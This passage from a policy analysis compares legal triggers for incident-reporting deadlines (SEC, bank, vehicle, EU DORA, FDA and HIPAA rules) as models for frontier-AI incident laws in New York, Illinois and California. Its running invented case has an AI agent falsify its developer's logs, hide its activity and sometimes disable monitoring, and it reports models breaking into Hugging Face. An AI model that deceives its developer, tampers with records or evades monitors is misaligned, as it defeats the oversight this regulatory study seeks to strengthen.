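Another complaint was that the trigger is largely outside a company's control. The SEC answered that companies can't control other events on the form either, such as the sudden departure of a senior officer. The complaint is strange because, although a company doesn't choose when it is attacked, the deadline runs from the company's own decision, over which it has a good deal of control.

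The US Attorney General can also postpone the filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The company may then wait up to 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary national security cases a final 60. After those 120 days, the SEC can grant more time. Asking for this postponement doesn't necessarily start the clock, since KPMG (2023) reports SEC staff guidance that consulting the Justice Department does not necessarily mean the company has determined that the incident is material. A company can therefore warn the government on the first day while it is still assessing whether the incident is material to investors.

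### Conduct the SEC calls unreasonable delay

If the clock starts only when a company makes a determination, the company could delay the deadline by putting off the decision. The SEC expected this, and its 2022 proposal required a determination "as soon as reasonably practicable" after discovery. Several commenters said this would push companies to decide before they had enough information, and others found it too vague to follow. An association of state securities regulators thought it was reasonable. In the final rule, the SEC changed the wording to "without unreasonable delay".

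The new wording is somewhat more lenient. An investigator could have asked under the proposal whether the company was able to decide sooner, but under the final rule would ask whether it had a good reason for the time it took. A company that could have decided on a Tuesday but waited until Friday for the result of one more sensible test might fail the proposed standard but would probably pass the one the SEC adopted.

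The SEC also gave examples of delay that it would consider unreasonable:

- A board committee has to decide, and the company intentionally defers the meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene the members.
- During an incident, the company rewrites its procedures to gain time, for instance by extending the deadlines for assessing severity.
- It changes the criteria for reporting an incident to management, or adds other steps that hold up the decision.

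A company that already knows enough to decide whether an incident is material cannot delay the decision because its investigation is unfinished. The SEC's examples are attacks on a company's most important systems and the theft of large quantities of particularly important data. A company may know within days that such an incident is material, even though it may not know the full extent for months.

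These examples would count against the committee in the invented case. If its members can normally meet within a week, they should have met by day 16, and the filing would have been due on day 20, not day 34. The company would have to explain the extra two weeks, and waiting for the full report would be a poor explanation if the recovered commands had already settled the question.

The standard's weakness is that it relies so much on a company's own habits. The SEC declined to create a formal safe harbour for good-faith decisions because it considered following normal internal practices and disclosure controls enough to show good faith. But a company whose committee always takes three weeks can call that its normal practice, and a frontier developer that set up its committee last month has no normal practice to depart from. The point about knowing enough doesn't depend on habit, so it is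 more useful to borrow for AI incidents.

Another SEC change makes delay harder to see. The proposed rule would have required companies to disclose when they discovered an incident, but the final rule requires them to describe the material aspects of its "timing" and doesn't specifically mention discovery. A commenter had argued that the discovery date could confuse investors if the company had detected the incident long ago but only recently learned the fact that made it material. The state AI laws don't specifically require the discovery date either.

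### How quickly companies have filed

The available studies measure the time from detection to filing. Debevoise (2024), a law firm that tracks these filings, found that eight companies, over 70% of its sample, had filed within four business days of detecting the incident. Morrison's *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (2024) reports that Debevoise's sample had 11 companies and that the average time from detection to filing was 5.45 business days. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) covered 26 companies.

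| Companies filing under Item 1.05 | Period | Average, detection to filing | Filed within four business days of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | December 18, 2023 to March 28, 2024 | 5.45 business days | 8 |
| 26 | December 2023 to February 2025 | 7.88 business days (median 4.5) | "nearly half" |

If the first 11 companies are all among the 26, the other 15 took about 9.7 business days on average, and no more than four of them filed within four days of detection. So the later filers were slower, though one or two very slow companies could account for much of the difference in a group this small.

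These times are short for a rule that lets a company choose when the clock starts. Most of the early filers would have met a deadline of four business days even if it had run from detection, which might reassure a regulator worried about stalling.

The figures are weaker evidence than they look because they include only companies that filed. They leave out companies that are still deliberating after six months and companies that wrongly concluded that their incidents were immaterial. The incidents were also hard to hide. Debevoise found that 65% of the filers disclosed a disruption to their operations, which customers may notice before the company has decided whether the incident is material. A developer whose AI agent makes false log entries doesn't face the same pressure to disclose, because customers see no disruption.

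The figures also don't measure how long companies took to reach a determination, because some filed before making one. V.F. Corporation, a clothing company, filed under Item 1.05 on December 15, 2023, three days before the rule took effect, and said it had not yet determined whether the incident was reasonably likely to have a material impact on its finances. According to Morrison, nine of the first 11 companies identified no material impact.

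### Filing before a decision

On May 21, 2024, Gerding (2024), a member of the SEC's staff, warned that if companies reported every incident under Item 1.05, investors might mistake immaterial incidents for material ones, and the reverse. He encouraged companies to report incidents they considered immaterial or had not yet assessed under Item 8.01, which is for voluntary announcements of other events. If a company later determines that such an incident is material, it must file under Item 1.05 within four business days of that determination.

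The guidance also covers an incident so serious that a company judges it material before knowing its impact. In that case the company should file under Item 1.05 and add the impact later.

Between May 24 and July 26, 2024, SEC staff sent 14 letters questioning companies' filings, according to Debevoise. One went to AT&T, which had reported under Item 1.05 that hackers stole call and text records for nearly all its customers, but said it had not determined whether the theft would materially affect its finances. AT&T argued that an incident could be material without having any material impact to disclose, and the staff disagreed.

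After the statement, companies quickly shifted from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01. Debevoise counted 17 companies that reported incidents under Item 1.05 before the statement and nine in the rest of 2024. Under Item 8.01, it counted six in 2024 before the statement and 28 after it. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that 26 of the 41 companies that had disclosed incidents since April 2024 used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05.

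By May 2026, 29 companies had filed under Item 1.05, the heading for material incidents, and 50 had filed voluntarily under Item 8.01, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), which reports an update of Debevoise's tracker. Five companies had used both items, so at most one in ten of the voluntary filers had also filed under Item 1.05.

One explanation is that most of these incidents were minor. Levi Strauss, for example, used Item 8.01 in August 2026 to report that an intruder had gained access to three employees' computers, with no interruption to its business. Another is that a company can announce an incident early, appear open, and never complete the assessment that would require it to disclose more. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and each probably applies to some companies.

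Even so, an early notice that leaves the legal question open would be useful for AI incidents. A developer could tell DIGIT, the New York office that receives the reports, what its agent did without conceding that the event was a critical safety incident. The office would learn of the event weeks sooner, and the developer would lose little by waiting for its committee to classify it.

### Enforcement and the rule's status in 2026

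Nobody has tested how many days of deliberation are unreasonable. In February 2025 Debevoise reported that the SEC had brought no enforcement action under the new rule, and in May 2026 ComplianceHub.Wiki still knew of none for a late filing.

The nearest case concerns Flagstar, a bank hit by a cyberattack in January 2021, before Item 1.05 existed. On January 25 it announced that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information. According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that the attackers had taken sensitive customer data. It corrected the announcement on February 9. In December 2024 Flagstar agreed to pay $3.5 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

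The SEC's main objection was that the announcement was misleading, but it also faulted how the bank made decisions. Flagstar's procedures didn't explain what to consider in assessing materiality, who was responsible for the assessment, or how to document it. Checking procedures is a practical way to police a determination trigger, because the regulator doesn't have to prove when the bank should have decided. However, it won't catch a company that has excellent written procedures but decides slowly.

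The rule was still in force in 2026, but it has opponents. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists responses from a bank, a manufacturers' association, consumer groups and others to a petition to rescind Item 1.05. In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of Regulation S-K, the agency's main body of disclosure requirements. He said it often compels companies to publish immaterial information (summarised in Debevoise, 2026). Thomson Reuters' *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions* reports that the SEC planned to propose changes in the autumn. Item 1.05 is part of Form 8-K rather than Regulation S-K, so the reform could leave it unchanged.

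### The 36-hour rule for banks

American bank regulators proposed a belief trigger but replaced it with a determination trigger in the final rule. The proposed rule required a bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours of when it "believes in good faith" that a serious computer-security incident has occurred, according to the FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021). The final rule, announced on November 18 in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies approve final rule requiring computer-security incident notification* (2021), counts the 36 hours from when the bank "determines" that one has occurred.

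The agencies agreed with commenters that good-faith belief was too subjective and imprecise, and they expected a bank to need a reasonable amount of time to make its determination. Morgan Lewis' *Federal Banking Agencies Adopt New Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements* (2021) calls the new standard "more objective". It is more objective in that a determination usually leaves a dated record, while an engineer may hold a belief without recording it. But the standard doesn't depend on what a reasonable person would conclude, so a bank that unreasonably overlooks evidence in its own logs has not made a determination.

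The agencies had identified a real problem, since good-faith belief is also a subjective test and it is hard to establish when the belief began. But they could have fixed it by requiring a *reasonable* belief, as Illinois later did for AI, which would have given them an objective test that started the clock earlier.

The agencies also narrowed what banks have to report. According to Morgan Lewis, they limited the definition of a computer-security incident to actual rather than potential harm, and replaced "could" with "reasonably likely to" in describing which incidents to report. Together with the new trigger, these changes mean that banks file fewer reports and file them somewhat later.

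The rule's stated purpose is to alert regulators quickly. The OCC (2021), which regulates national banks, wrote that early awareness would help the agencies respond to threats before they became systemic. The rule requires notice "as soon as possible" and within 36 hours, but both limits run from the bank's determination, and the notification clause doesn't specify how quickly the bank must make it. The SEC's rule is stricter about the timing of the determination, although its purpose is less urgent.

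New York's Department of Financial Services, which administers the RAISE Act through DIGIT, also starts the 72-hour clock in its cybersecurity rule at determination.

### Whether a company can escape by not deciding

If only a determination starts the clock, as in Governor Hochul's memo on the RAISE Act, a company that never makes one seems never to be late. American courts considered a version of this argument in a 1980s case about car brakes.

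Under federal vehicle safety law, a manufacturer must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) if it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. It has five working days after that determination to do so, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014). The same period applies when a manufacturer decides that a vehicle doesn't meet a federal safety standard, according to a court complaint published by NHTSA (2013).

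Read literally, this wording leaves the timing to the manufacturer. The government sued General Motors in 1983 over its X-cars, whose rear wheels allegedly locked under braking and made them skid. In an early ruling that year, the federal trial court in Washington held that the manufacturer's duties arose when it determined, *or should have determined*, that its vehicles had a safety-related defect, so it couldn't avoid them by declining to reach a conclusion. The court kept to that reading after the trial, in *U.S. v. General Motors Corp* (1987).

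The General Motors reading goes further than the SEC's approach because it starts the reporting clock on the date when the manufacturer should have decided. Under the SEC rule, a company that stalls breaks a separate duty to decide promptly, but its four-day clock does not start until it decides. In the invented case, five working days from the committee's decision would end on day 37. Under the General Motors reading, if the developer should have decided on day 9, the five days would end on day 16.

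The government nevertheless lost the X-car case because it couldn't prove that the cars had the defect. In earlier cases it had shown courts broken wheels and failed steering parts, but here it relied on circumstantial evidence, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988). An authority that relies on what a company should have determined has to prove that the determination would have been correct. For an AI model's deception, that would mean proving that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which may be harder than proving a brake defect.

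A New York court might not follow the vehicle cases. Judges had a strong reason to read "determined" broadly in vehicle law, because otherwise a manufacturer that stayed silent would have had no duty. The RAISE Act already has a reasonable-belief clause for a developer that has the facts but won't draw the conclusion. A court could give "determination" its ordinary meaning and apply the reasonable-belief clause to that developer, provided it also held that the earlier of the two triggers starts the clock. If the later one did, the vehicle cases would be the authority's best argument.

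### The ignition-switch case

General Motors was also at the centre of the best-known enforcement of the five-day rule. The ignition switches in some of its small cars could slip out of the "run" position, cutting power and sometimes preventing the airbags from inflating. Work Truck's *GM Fined $35M for Recall Delays* (2014) reports that the defect had been linked to 13 deaths. The NHTSA order gives most of the dates:

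| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 7 | GM notifies NHTSA of the defect in 619,122 vehicles |
| February 25 | GM adds 748,024 vehicles |
| February 26 | NHTSA opens an investigation into the timing |
| March 28 | GM adds 823,788 vehicles, for a total of 2,190,934 |
| May 16 | NHTSA announces the settlement |

According to GM's own chronology, its decision committee voted for the first recall on Friday, January 31. The first report, on February 7, came on the fifth working day after the vote, so it was on time if the clock started then.

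GM nevertheless admitted failing to notify NHTSA within five working days and agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum penalty for a related series of violations. The admission makes sense only if the five days began before the committee voted. The order doesn't say when they began, so it gives little guidance on how early a company should decide. It is also a settlement, and GM may have had reasons to sign it unrelated to the legal meaning of "determined". In September 2015 the company consented to a criminal charge of scheming to conceal the defect from its regulator, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2015).

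The order gives more guidance on committees. GM may not delay a meeting about a possible recall because it hasn't yet found the precise cause of a defect, a remedy, or a plan for applying the remedy. It must also reduce the number of steps before a decision and move safety concerns reasonably quickly to the people who decide on recalls. Most of GM's obligations under the order lasted three years, but the ban on delaying meetings has no end date. NHTSA's chief counsel had earlier told industry lawyers that a manufacturer can't delay a finding while a safety problem goes through several committees, according to Safety Research & Strategies.

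A developer could adopt the same restriction in its published safety framework. In the invented case, the committee would then have to meet once the engineer had recovered the agent's commands, even if nobody yet knew why the model had hidden its activity or how to stop it from doing so again. Those questions matter a great deal for repairing the model but have little bearing on whether it deceived its developer.

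The fine itself was small. The law allowed $7,000 per vehicle, or about $15.3 billion in total, but the cap reduced it to about $16 per vehicle. The U.S. Department of Transportation asked Congress to raise the cap to $300 million. Large developers that report late in New York or Illinois face at most $1 million for a first violation, so a company that expected a report to do it serious harm might risk the fine.

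NHTSA has at least used its powers repeatedly. In its remarks on the settlement, NHTSA (2014) counted $124.5 million in fines against six manufacturers over five years. CNN/Money's *Gov't safety agency* (2005) reported that GM had earlier paid $1 million over a late recall of 636,000 vehicles with faulty windshield wipers. Because crashes happen in public and drivers complain, NHTSA can compare a manufacturer's account with what was happening on the roads. An AI authority will often lack that advantage. For example, there may be no outside record when an agent falsifies logs inside its developer's systems.

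### DORA's limit of 24 hours from awareness

A second deadline that runs from awareness can avoid some of the slow work of proving when a company should have decided. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has covered banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, a firm must send its first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

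Suppose a bank becomes aware of a failure in its payment system at 9:00 on Monday. If it classifies the incident as major at noon, the notification is due at 16:00. If it has reached a provisional view but wants a senior manager's approval, its time still runs out at 9:00 on Tuesday.

An outer time limit that runs from awareness fixes part of the problem with a determination trigger. To enforce it, a supervisor only has to show when the bank became aware of the incident, which the bank's alerts and tickets will usually establish, rather than when the bank should have classified it. The AI Act also sets outer limits for high-risk systems, measured in days.

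DORA's limit has an exception, however, for incidents that a firm classifies as major only after the 24 hours have passed. The notification is then due four hours after the classification, with these results for the bank:

| Bank classifies the incident as major | Notification due |
|---|---|
| Monday, 12:00 | Monday, 16:00 |
| Tuesday, 8:00 | Tuesday, 9:00 |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Tuesday, 14:00 |
| Thursday, 12:00 | Thursday, 16:00 |

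A bank that classifies the incident at 8:00 on Tuesday has one hour to report it, while a bank that classifies it two hours later has four hours. A bank that doesn't classify it until Thursday can report it on Thursday. The 24-hour limit therefore restricts the delay only for firms that classify the incident in time. For other firms, the clock starts when they make that determination.

The exception makes sense because duration is one of the criteria, so some incidents become major only as they continue. A small fault on Monday may not meet the definition until Wednesday, and a strict 24-hour limit would require banks to report many small faults in case they grew. The drawback is that when a classification comes late, the supervisor has to work out whether the incident grew or the bank was slow to assess it.

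That question is easier to answer under DORA than it would be under the state AI laws. DORA requires firms to classify their incidents, and many of the criteria have numerical thresholds, such as the share of clients affected or the hours of downtime, so a supervisor can check when an incident met them. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" has no such thresholds. If New York copied DORA's limit together with its exception, a developer could argue that its incident became a critical safety incident only when the committee classified it as one.

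It is also debatable when the 24 hours start. A firm has to be aware of *the incident*, which could mean the first alert or the confirmed failure, and a few hours of checking would use up much of that time.

A firmer limit for AI incidents would require the developer to report within a fixed number of days of learning of the suspicious behaviour, even if it had not yet classified the event. The authority would receive some reports about events that turned out not to be critical safety incidents. If the developer could mark an unclassified event as undetermined in its report, as companies do in effect when they use the SEC's Item 8.01, it could meet the deadline without prejudging its committee's decision.

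## Whose knowledge counts, and whether a developer has to look

When a deadline runs from the day a developer learns of suspicious behaviour, the start date depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. An engineer can know about the behaviour weeks before a senior officer does. The same problem arises with every trigger except occurrence.

Suppose that in the invented case an outside contractor recovers the agent's commands. The developer hired the contractor to measure how well the agent writes code, and on day 9 the contractor comes across the false log entries. The news then moves up the company:

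| Who learns of the commands | Day | 72 hours end | 15 days end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor | 9 | 12 | 24 |
| The engineer supervising the contract | 11 | 14 | 26 |
| The head of the safety team | 14 | 17 | 29 |
| The chief safety officer | 18 | 21 | 33 |

Counting from the officer's knowledge rather than the contractor's adds nine days to either deadline. If only the officer's knowledge counted, the company could gain more time by briefing its officers only once a month.

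### Any employee, or only some

Under the US medical device rule *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (eCFR), a manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when information "from any source" reasonably suggests that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause such harm. The report is due within 30 calendar days after the manufacturer receives the information or otherwise becomes aware of it.

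The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines "become aware" as the moment an employee acquires information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. For a manufacturer's ordinary 30-day report, any employee's knowledge counts. The 30 days start when a technician hears from a nurse that an infusion pump delivered too much of a drug, even if the technician tells nobody.

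A manufacturer has only five working days to report a danger that needs urgent action to protect public health. For this deadline, an employee's knowledge counts if the employee supervises regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or has duties that include collecting and reporting adverse events. Such an employee can become aware of the danger from a single event or from a trend across many.

The difference makes sense because thirty days is enough time for a technician's news to reach somebody who understands it, but five days may not be. The shorter deadline therefore starts only when somebody who can recognise the danger knows about it. A 72-hour deadline that any employee's knowledge could start would be hard on a company whose customer support worker read an alarming email on a Friday evening.

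It is less clear whether a contractor's knowledge counts. The manufacturer's definition refers to its employees, so in the invented case the clock would start with the engineer on day 11. The definition for hospitals is broader and counts medical personnel who are "otherwise formally affiliated" with them.

The state AI laws have no such definition. In the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the clock starts with "the frontier developer learning" the facts, and a frontier developer is a "person", which includes a corporation. The bill defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it uses the term to protect whistleblowers, not to decide what the company knows.

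A court would probably fall back on the general law of agency, under which a company usually knows what its employees and agents learn while doing their jobs. The engineer's knowledge would then count from day 11. The contractor's would count from day 9 if the developer directed the work closely enough to make the contractor its legal agent, but perhaps not if the contractor was an independent evaluator that chose its own methods. The federal rule for consumer products is more precise, since it counts what an employee knows if that employee is able to appreciate the information.

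A state agency with rulemaking power could remove most of the doubt by counting the knowledge of any employee or contractor whose work includes testing, monitoring or securing the model. That would include the people most likely to find an incident and leave out the customer support worker.

### Late reports under a clear rule

Even with a clear definition, many device reports arrive late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined manufacturers' initial reports to the FDA from September 2019 to December 2022, comparing the date the manufacturer said it was notified of each event with the date the FDA received the report.

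The sample contained 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers. About 2.9 million concerned malfunctions, 1.6 million injuries and 13,587 deaths. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

| Time from notification to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
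| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

By the manufacturers' own dates, about 600,000 reports (13.5%) were late, including 1,004 about deaths. Excluding reports without usable dates raises the share to 16%. BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports must include the ones without usable dates, some of which may have been on time.

Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, reports that three companies sent more than half of the late reports. Becton Dickinson (BD) sent 25.2%, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1%. Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. Reports about one glucose monitor made up 7% of the late reports, and all of these arrived in the month its maker issued a recall. Before then, reports about the monitor had arrived steadily and on time.

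The researchers couldn't tell why companies were late; some may have withheld bad news, and others may have been checking what had happened. BD told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that it found reportable events when it reviewed 2 million service records going back to 2018, after an inspection in March 2020. It said its reports didn't come from delayed customer complaints.

That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't obviously excuse the delay. If a service record contained enough to suggest a reportable event, the employee who wrote it had that information in 2018, and any employee's knowledge is enough to start the clock. BD's reply also shows that the study's results depend on the awareness date each manufacturer enters. The same reports could have counted as on time if BD had entered the date of its review, so a manufacturer can make a late report look prompt by entering a later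 date.

The true share of late reports could therefore be higher than 13.5%. The researchers recommended that the FDA require the notification date in electronic reports, which would fix missing dates but not false ones. Nobody could repeat even this study with reports under the state AI laws, which don't require developers to state when they learned of the incident.

### An alert that nobody has read

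Frontier developers increasingly rely on software to monitor their models, so the first record of an incident may be one that nobody has seen. Suppose the monitor in the invented case is a language model. On day 4 it issues an alert that quotes the agent's commands and identifies the false entries, but nobody opens the alert until day 8.

The device rule partly supports both dates. Its definition requires an *employee* to have acquired the information, and software isn't an employee, which supports day 8. But the reporting duty also runs from the day a manufacturer "receives" information, and an alert, like a letter, arguably reaches a company when it arrives in the inbox. Neither provision mentions automated alerts, but the definition is the better guide because it was written for this purpose.

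Starting the clock when an alert is delivered would be easy to enforce, since the system records the time. With a 72-hour period, though, the report would be due on day 7, before anybody had opened the alert. A monitor at a large developer may raise thousands of alerts a day, most of them false. If the law treated the developer as knowing the contents of every alert, the developer could reduce its legal exposure by making the monitor less sensitive.

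The alert's contents also matter. The original alert on day 4 flagged only an inconsistency in the logs, so it wouldn't have supported a reasonable belief even if an engineer had read it at once.

A developer has a weaker excuse for not reviewing an alert if its software acted on it. Suppose the monitor automatically suspended the agent's access on day 4. The developer had then decided in advance that such a finding was reliable enough to act on, so it would struggle to explain why no person needed to look at it for four days. The suspension shows that somebody should have known about the finding, though not that anyone did.

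### Reasonable diligence in health privacy

Under the American health-privacy rules of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), as set out in the eCFR, a hospital or other covered organisation counts as discovering a breach of patients' data on the first day it knows of the breach, or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. It has to notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days of that date, according to d3rx's *HIPAA Individual Breach Notification (45 CFR 164.404)*.

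The rule counts what any member of an organization's workforce or any of its agents knows, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The one exception is the person who committed the breach, since otherwise a nurse who secretly copied records would start the hospital's clock by doing so. An AI law would need a similar exception if it counted what software records as the developer's knowledge. The deceptive AI agent's commands are in the developer's storage from day 0, so counting them would start the clock when the incident occurs, even under a law that starts it at awareness.

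In commentary reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, the Department of Health and Human Services says reasonable diligence means the "business care and prudence" expected of somebody trying to comply with the law in similar circumstances. Under this test, the clock would start when a careful developer would have opened the detailed alert. If that was day 5, a 72-hour report would be due on day 8, compared with day 7 if the clock starts at delivery and day 11 if it starts only when the alert is read.

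Outside companies that handle patients' data for a hospital have to meet the same test. eCFR's *Notification by a business associate* requires such a company to notify the hospital after discovering a breach, and treats the breach as discovered once the company knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. A similar duty for outside evaluators of AI models would cover those who aren't the developer's agents and would otherwise have no obligation to pass on what they find.

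The device rule doesn't go as far as HIPAA's test, which can apply even to a breach that nobody has noticed. Once an event has come to a manufacturer's attention, the device rule requires the manufacturer to investigate it and to include in its report what it could learn by testing the device or contacting whoever reported the event.

That makes the start date hypothetical. If a developer has no monitor, an authority has to argue that a careful developer would have had one, that it would have raised an alert, and that staff would have read the alert by a certain day. Frontier developers have also had less time than hospitals to develop common security practices, and if most of them monitor their models poorly, a poor monitor may look reasonable.

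In Illinois, a large developer's own safety framework could help set the standard of diligence, because from 2028 the framework must cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. If a developer promised in its framework to review serious alerts within a day, it would struggle to argue that taking four days was diligent.

Under a diligence test with a 72-hour deadline, as under an occurrence trigger, a company that finds an old incident may already be late and so have a reason to keep quiet. HIPAA's 60-day deadline makes this less likely. For a short deadline, it seems better to start the clock when somebody actually learns the facts and to make the failure to look a separate violation. The company would then still have 72 hours to report on time, even if it were penalized for poor monitoring. In the Twitter case, the Irish regulator instead moved the date of awareness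 back to when the company ought to have known.

### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

A developer that has to report what it finds may prefer not to look. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed this problem in 1985 for sellers deciding whether to test product quality, and Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell did so in 2012 for product risks. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, compulsory disclosure gives consumers more of the information that firms have, but firms gather more information when they can keep bad results to themselves.

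A simple version of the argument uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a test finds a problem;
- *V* is the value to the developer of finding it;
- *L* is the cost of reporting it, including damage to the company's reputation;
- *c* is the cost of the test.

Without a reporting duty, the developer tests when *pV > c*. With one, it tests only when *p(V − L) > c*, assuming it reports what it finds. Suppose *p* = 0.1, *V* = 50, *L* = 30 and *c* = 3. Without the duty, the test is worth 5, which exceeds its cost, so the developer runs it. The duty lowers the test's value to 2, so the developer doesn't run it.

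A penalty for not looking can reverse that decision. Let *F* be the expected penalty for an undiscovered problem that diligence would have found. Testing avoids this penalty, so the developer tests if *p(V − L + F) > c*. With *F* = 15, the test is worth 0.1 × 35 = 3.5, which is again more than it costs. The developer will test whenever *F* is above 10.

An expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If an authority would discover and prove one such failure in four, an expected penalty of 15 requires a fine of 60. If one unit is $100,000, the test costs $300,000 and the fine would have to be $6 million. The maximum for a first violation in New York or Illinois is $1 million. Even a developer certain to pay that maximum would only be indifferent between testing and not testing. Neither law clearly penalises a developer for an incident it never discovered.

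Lowering the cost of reporting also works. In the example, the developer resumes testing even with no penalty once *L* falls below 20. Illinois lowers this cost somewhat by exempting incident reports from its Freedom of Information Act, so a report doesn't automatically become public.

With these values, the duty stops only tests that cost between 2 and 5. Cheaper tests are still worth running, and the developer wouldn't have run more expensive ones anyway. If a test costs 3, the duty stops it when the chance of finding a problem is between 6% and 15%. That is awkward for a law about catastrophic risk, because the most important problems to find may be unlikely ones.

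The state laws exempt deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer can run that evaluation without having to report the result as an incident. But when a model deceives its developer during ordinary work, the developer may have to report what it finds. The duty to report is therefore more likely to discourage a developer from reading its agents' logs than from testing the agents for deception.

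Nobody has measured how much it does so in practice for AI developers. *V* may be very large for them, because an agent that hides its actions can damage its developer's own systems. If *V* were 100 in the example, the test would be worth 7 even with the reporting duty. To avoid having to file a report, a developer might decide that its staff needn't read low-priority alerts, but it is unlikely to stop monitoring altogether.

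### Requiring developers to monitor and evaluate

A law can avoid this calculation by requiring the developer to look for incidents. OpenAI asked California for such a rule on August 21, 2026, a month after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed amending SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

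OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The agent in the invented case tampered with its own developer's logs, so the proposed monitoring requirement wouldn't cover it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company didn't say whether it would monitor models during training if the amendment failed. California's legislative session was then in its final days.

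Monitoring is expensive. OpenAI said its stronger safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, suggested competitors might find such costs harder to absorb. This objection to the cost has some force for a frontier developer with little revenue, but training a model with more than 10^26 operations already takes a great deal of money.

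Required monitoring would usually produce a dated first alert, which marks the earliest day the developer could have learned of the incident from its own systems. The alert wouldn't show when anyone read or understood it. A legislator who also wanted that date would have to require developers to review serious alerts within a set time. If a model switched the monitor off, the records would at least show when monitoring stopped and resumed.

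Required evaluations would reveal less about the start date. An evaluation shows what a model can do or tends to do under test conditions, usually before release, not when it later did so outside testing. But evaluation results can affect how quickly a belief becomes reasonable. In the earlier example of the two engineers, deception explained one alert in 100, and it took two pieces of evidence to make deception 97% likely. If evaluations had shown that the model often disabled monitoring, so that deception explained one such alert in ten, the first piece of evidence alone would have raised the probability to 95%. A developer with that evaluation on file could not reasonably blame a software fault for as long.

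### Finding out afterwards when a developer knew

An auditor can see material that a developer would not include in a report. From 2028, the Illinois bill requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor could compare the time of an alert with the time of the first meeting about it.

However, the audit covers the section on safety frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in the next section. An auditor could still examine incident handling, because the framework has to describe it, but wouldn't have to check whether each report met the 72-hour deadline. This may be an oversight, since the same bill lets a developer follow a federal rule instead only if that rule requires audits of incident reporting. An annual audit would also come too late to speed up a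 report, although it could expose a pattern of slow ones.

Timestamped logs give more exact evidence. A good alert system records when an alert arrived, who opened it and whom they told, and those records would establish most of the dates in the table at the start of this section. They wouldn't show what the person who opened the alert concluded. For example, an engineer may take an alert for a fault and close it within ten seconds, and the log would record only the opening and closing.

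The developer also owns the logs and could alter them, and in the invented case the agent has already written false entries. The developer can prevent the agent from tampering with the alert history by storing it where the agent has no access. To detect tampering by the developer, a law could require it to send an outside party a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, without sharing the log itself. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the log. It couldn't reveal an event that the developer never logged. The Illinois bill requires developers to keep their audit reports for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, but has no similar requirement for incident logs.

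Whistleblowers can report what people understood and said to each other, which logs omit. Illinois requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, to update the person who used it every month, and to share disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an engineer used the channel on day 10 to say that the agent had deceived the company, the company could hardly claim on day 30 that it hadn't known the facts. Its directors would also have known by the next quarterly briefing, unless the complaint was about one of them.

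California has a similar channel, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps. The law protects employees from retaliation, but not contractors or evaluation providers, so the contractor who found the commands on day 9 might have good reason to stay silent. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, though an employee can also sue.

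An employee who suspects a missed deadline needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law to qualify for protection, but may not know whether it has already filed a report. LawAI points out that this gives developers a reason to tell their staff when they have reported. An undefined trigger adds to the uncertainty, because an engineer who saw the commands on day 9 can't be sure whether California's 15 days began then or when the safety committee met.

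## The 2026 incidents dated under each wording

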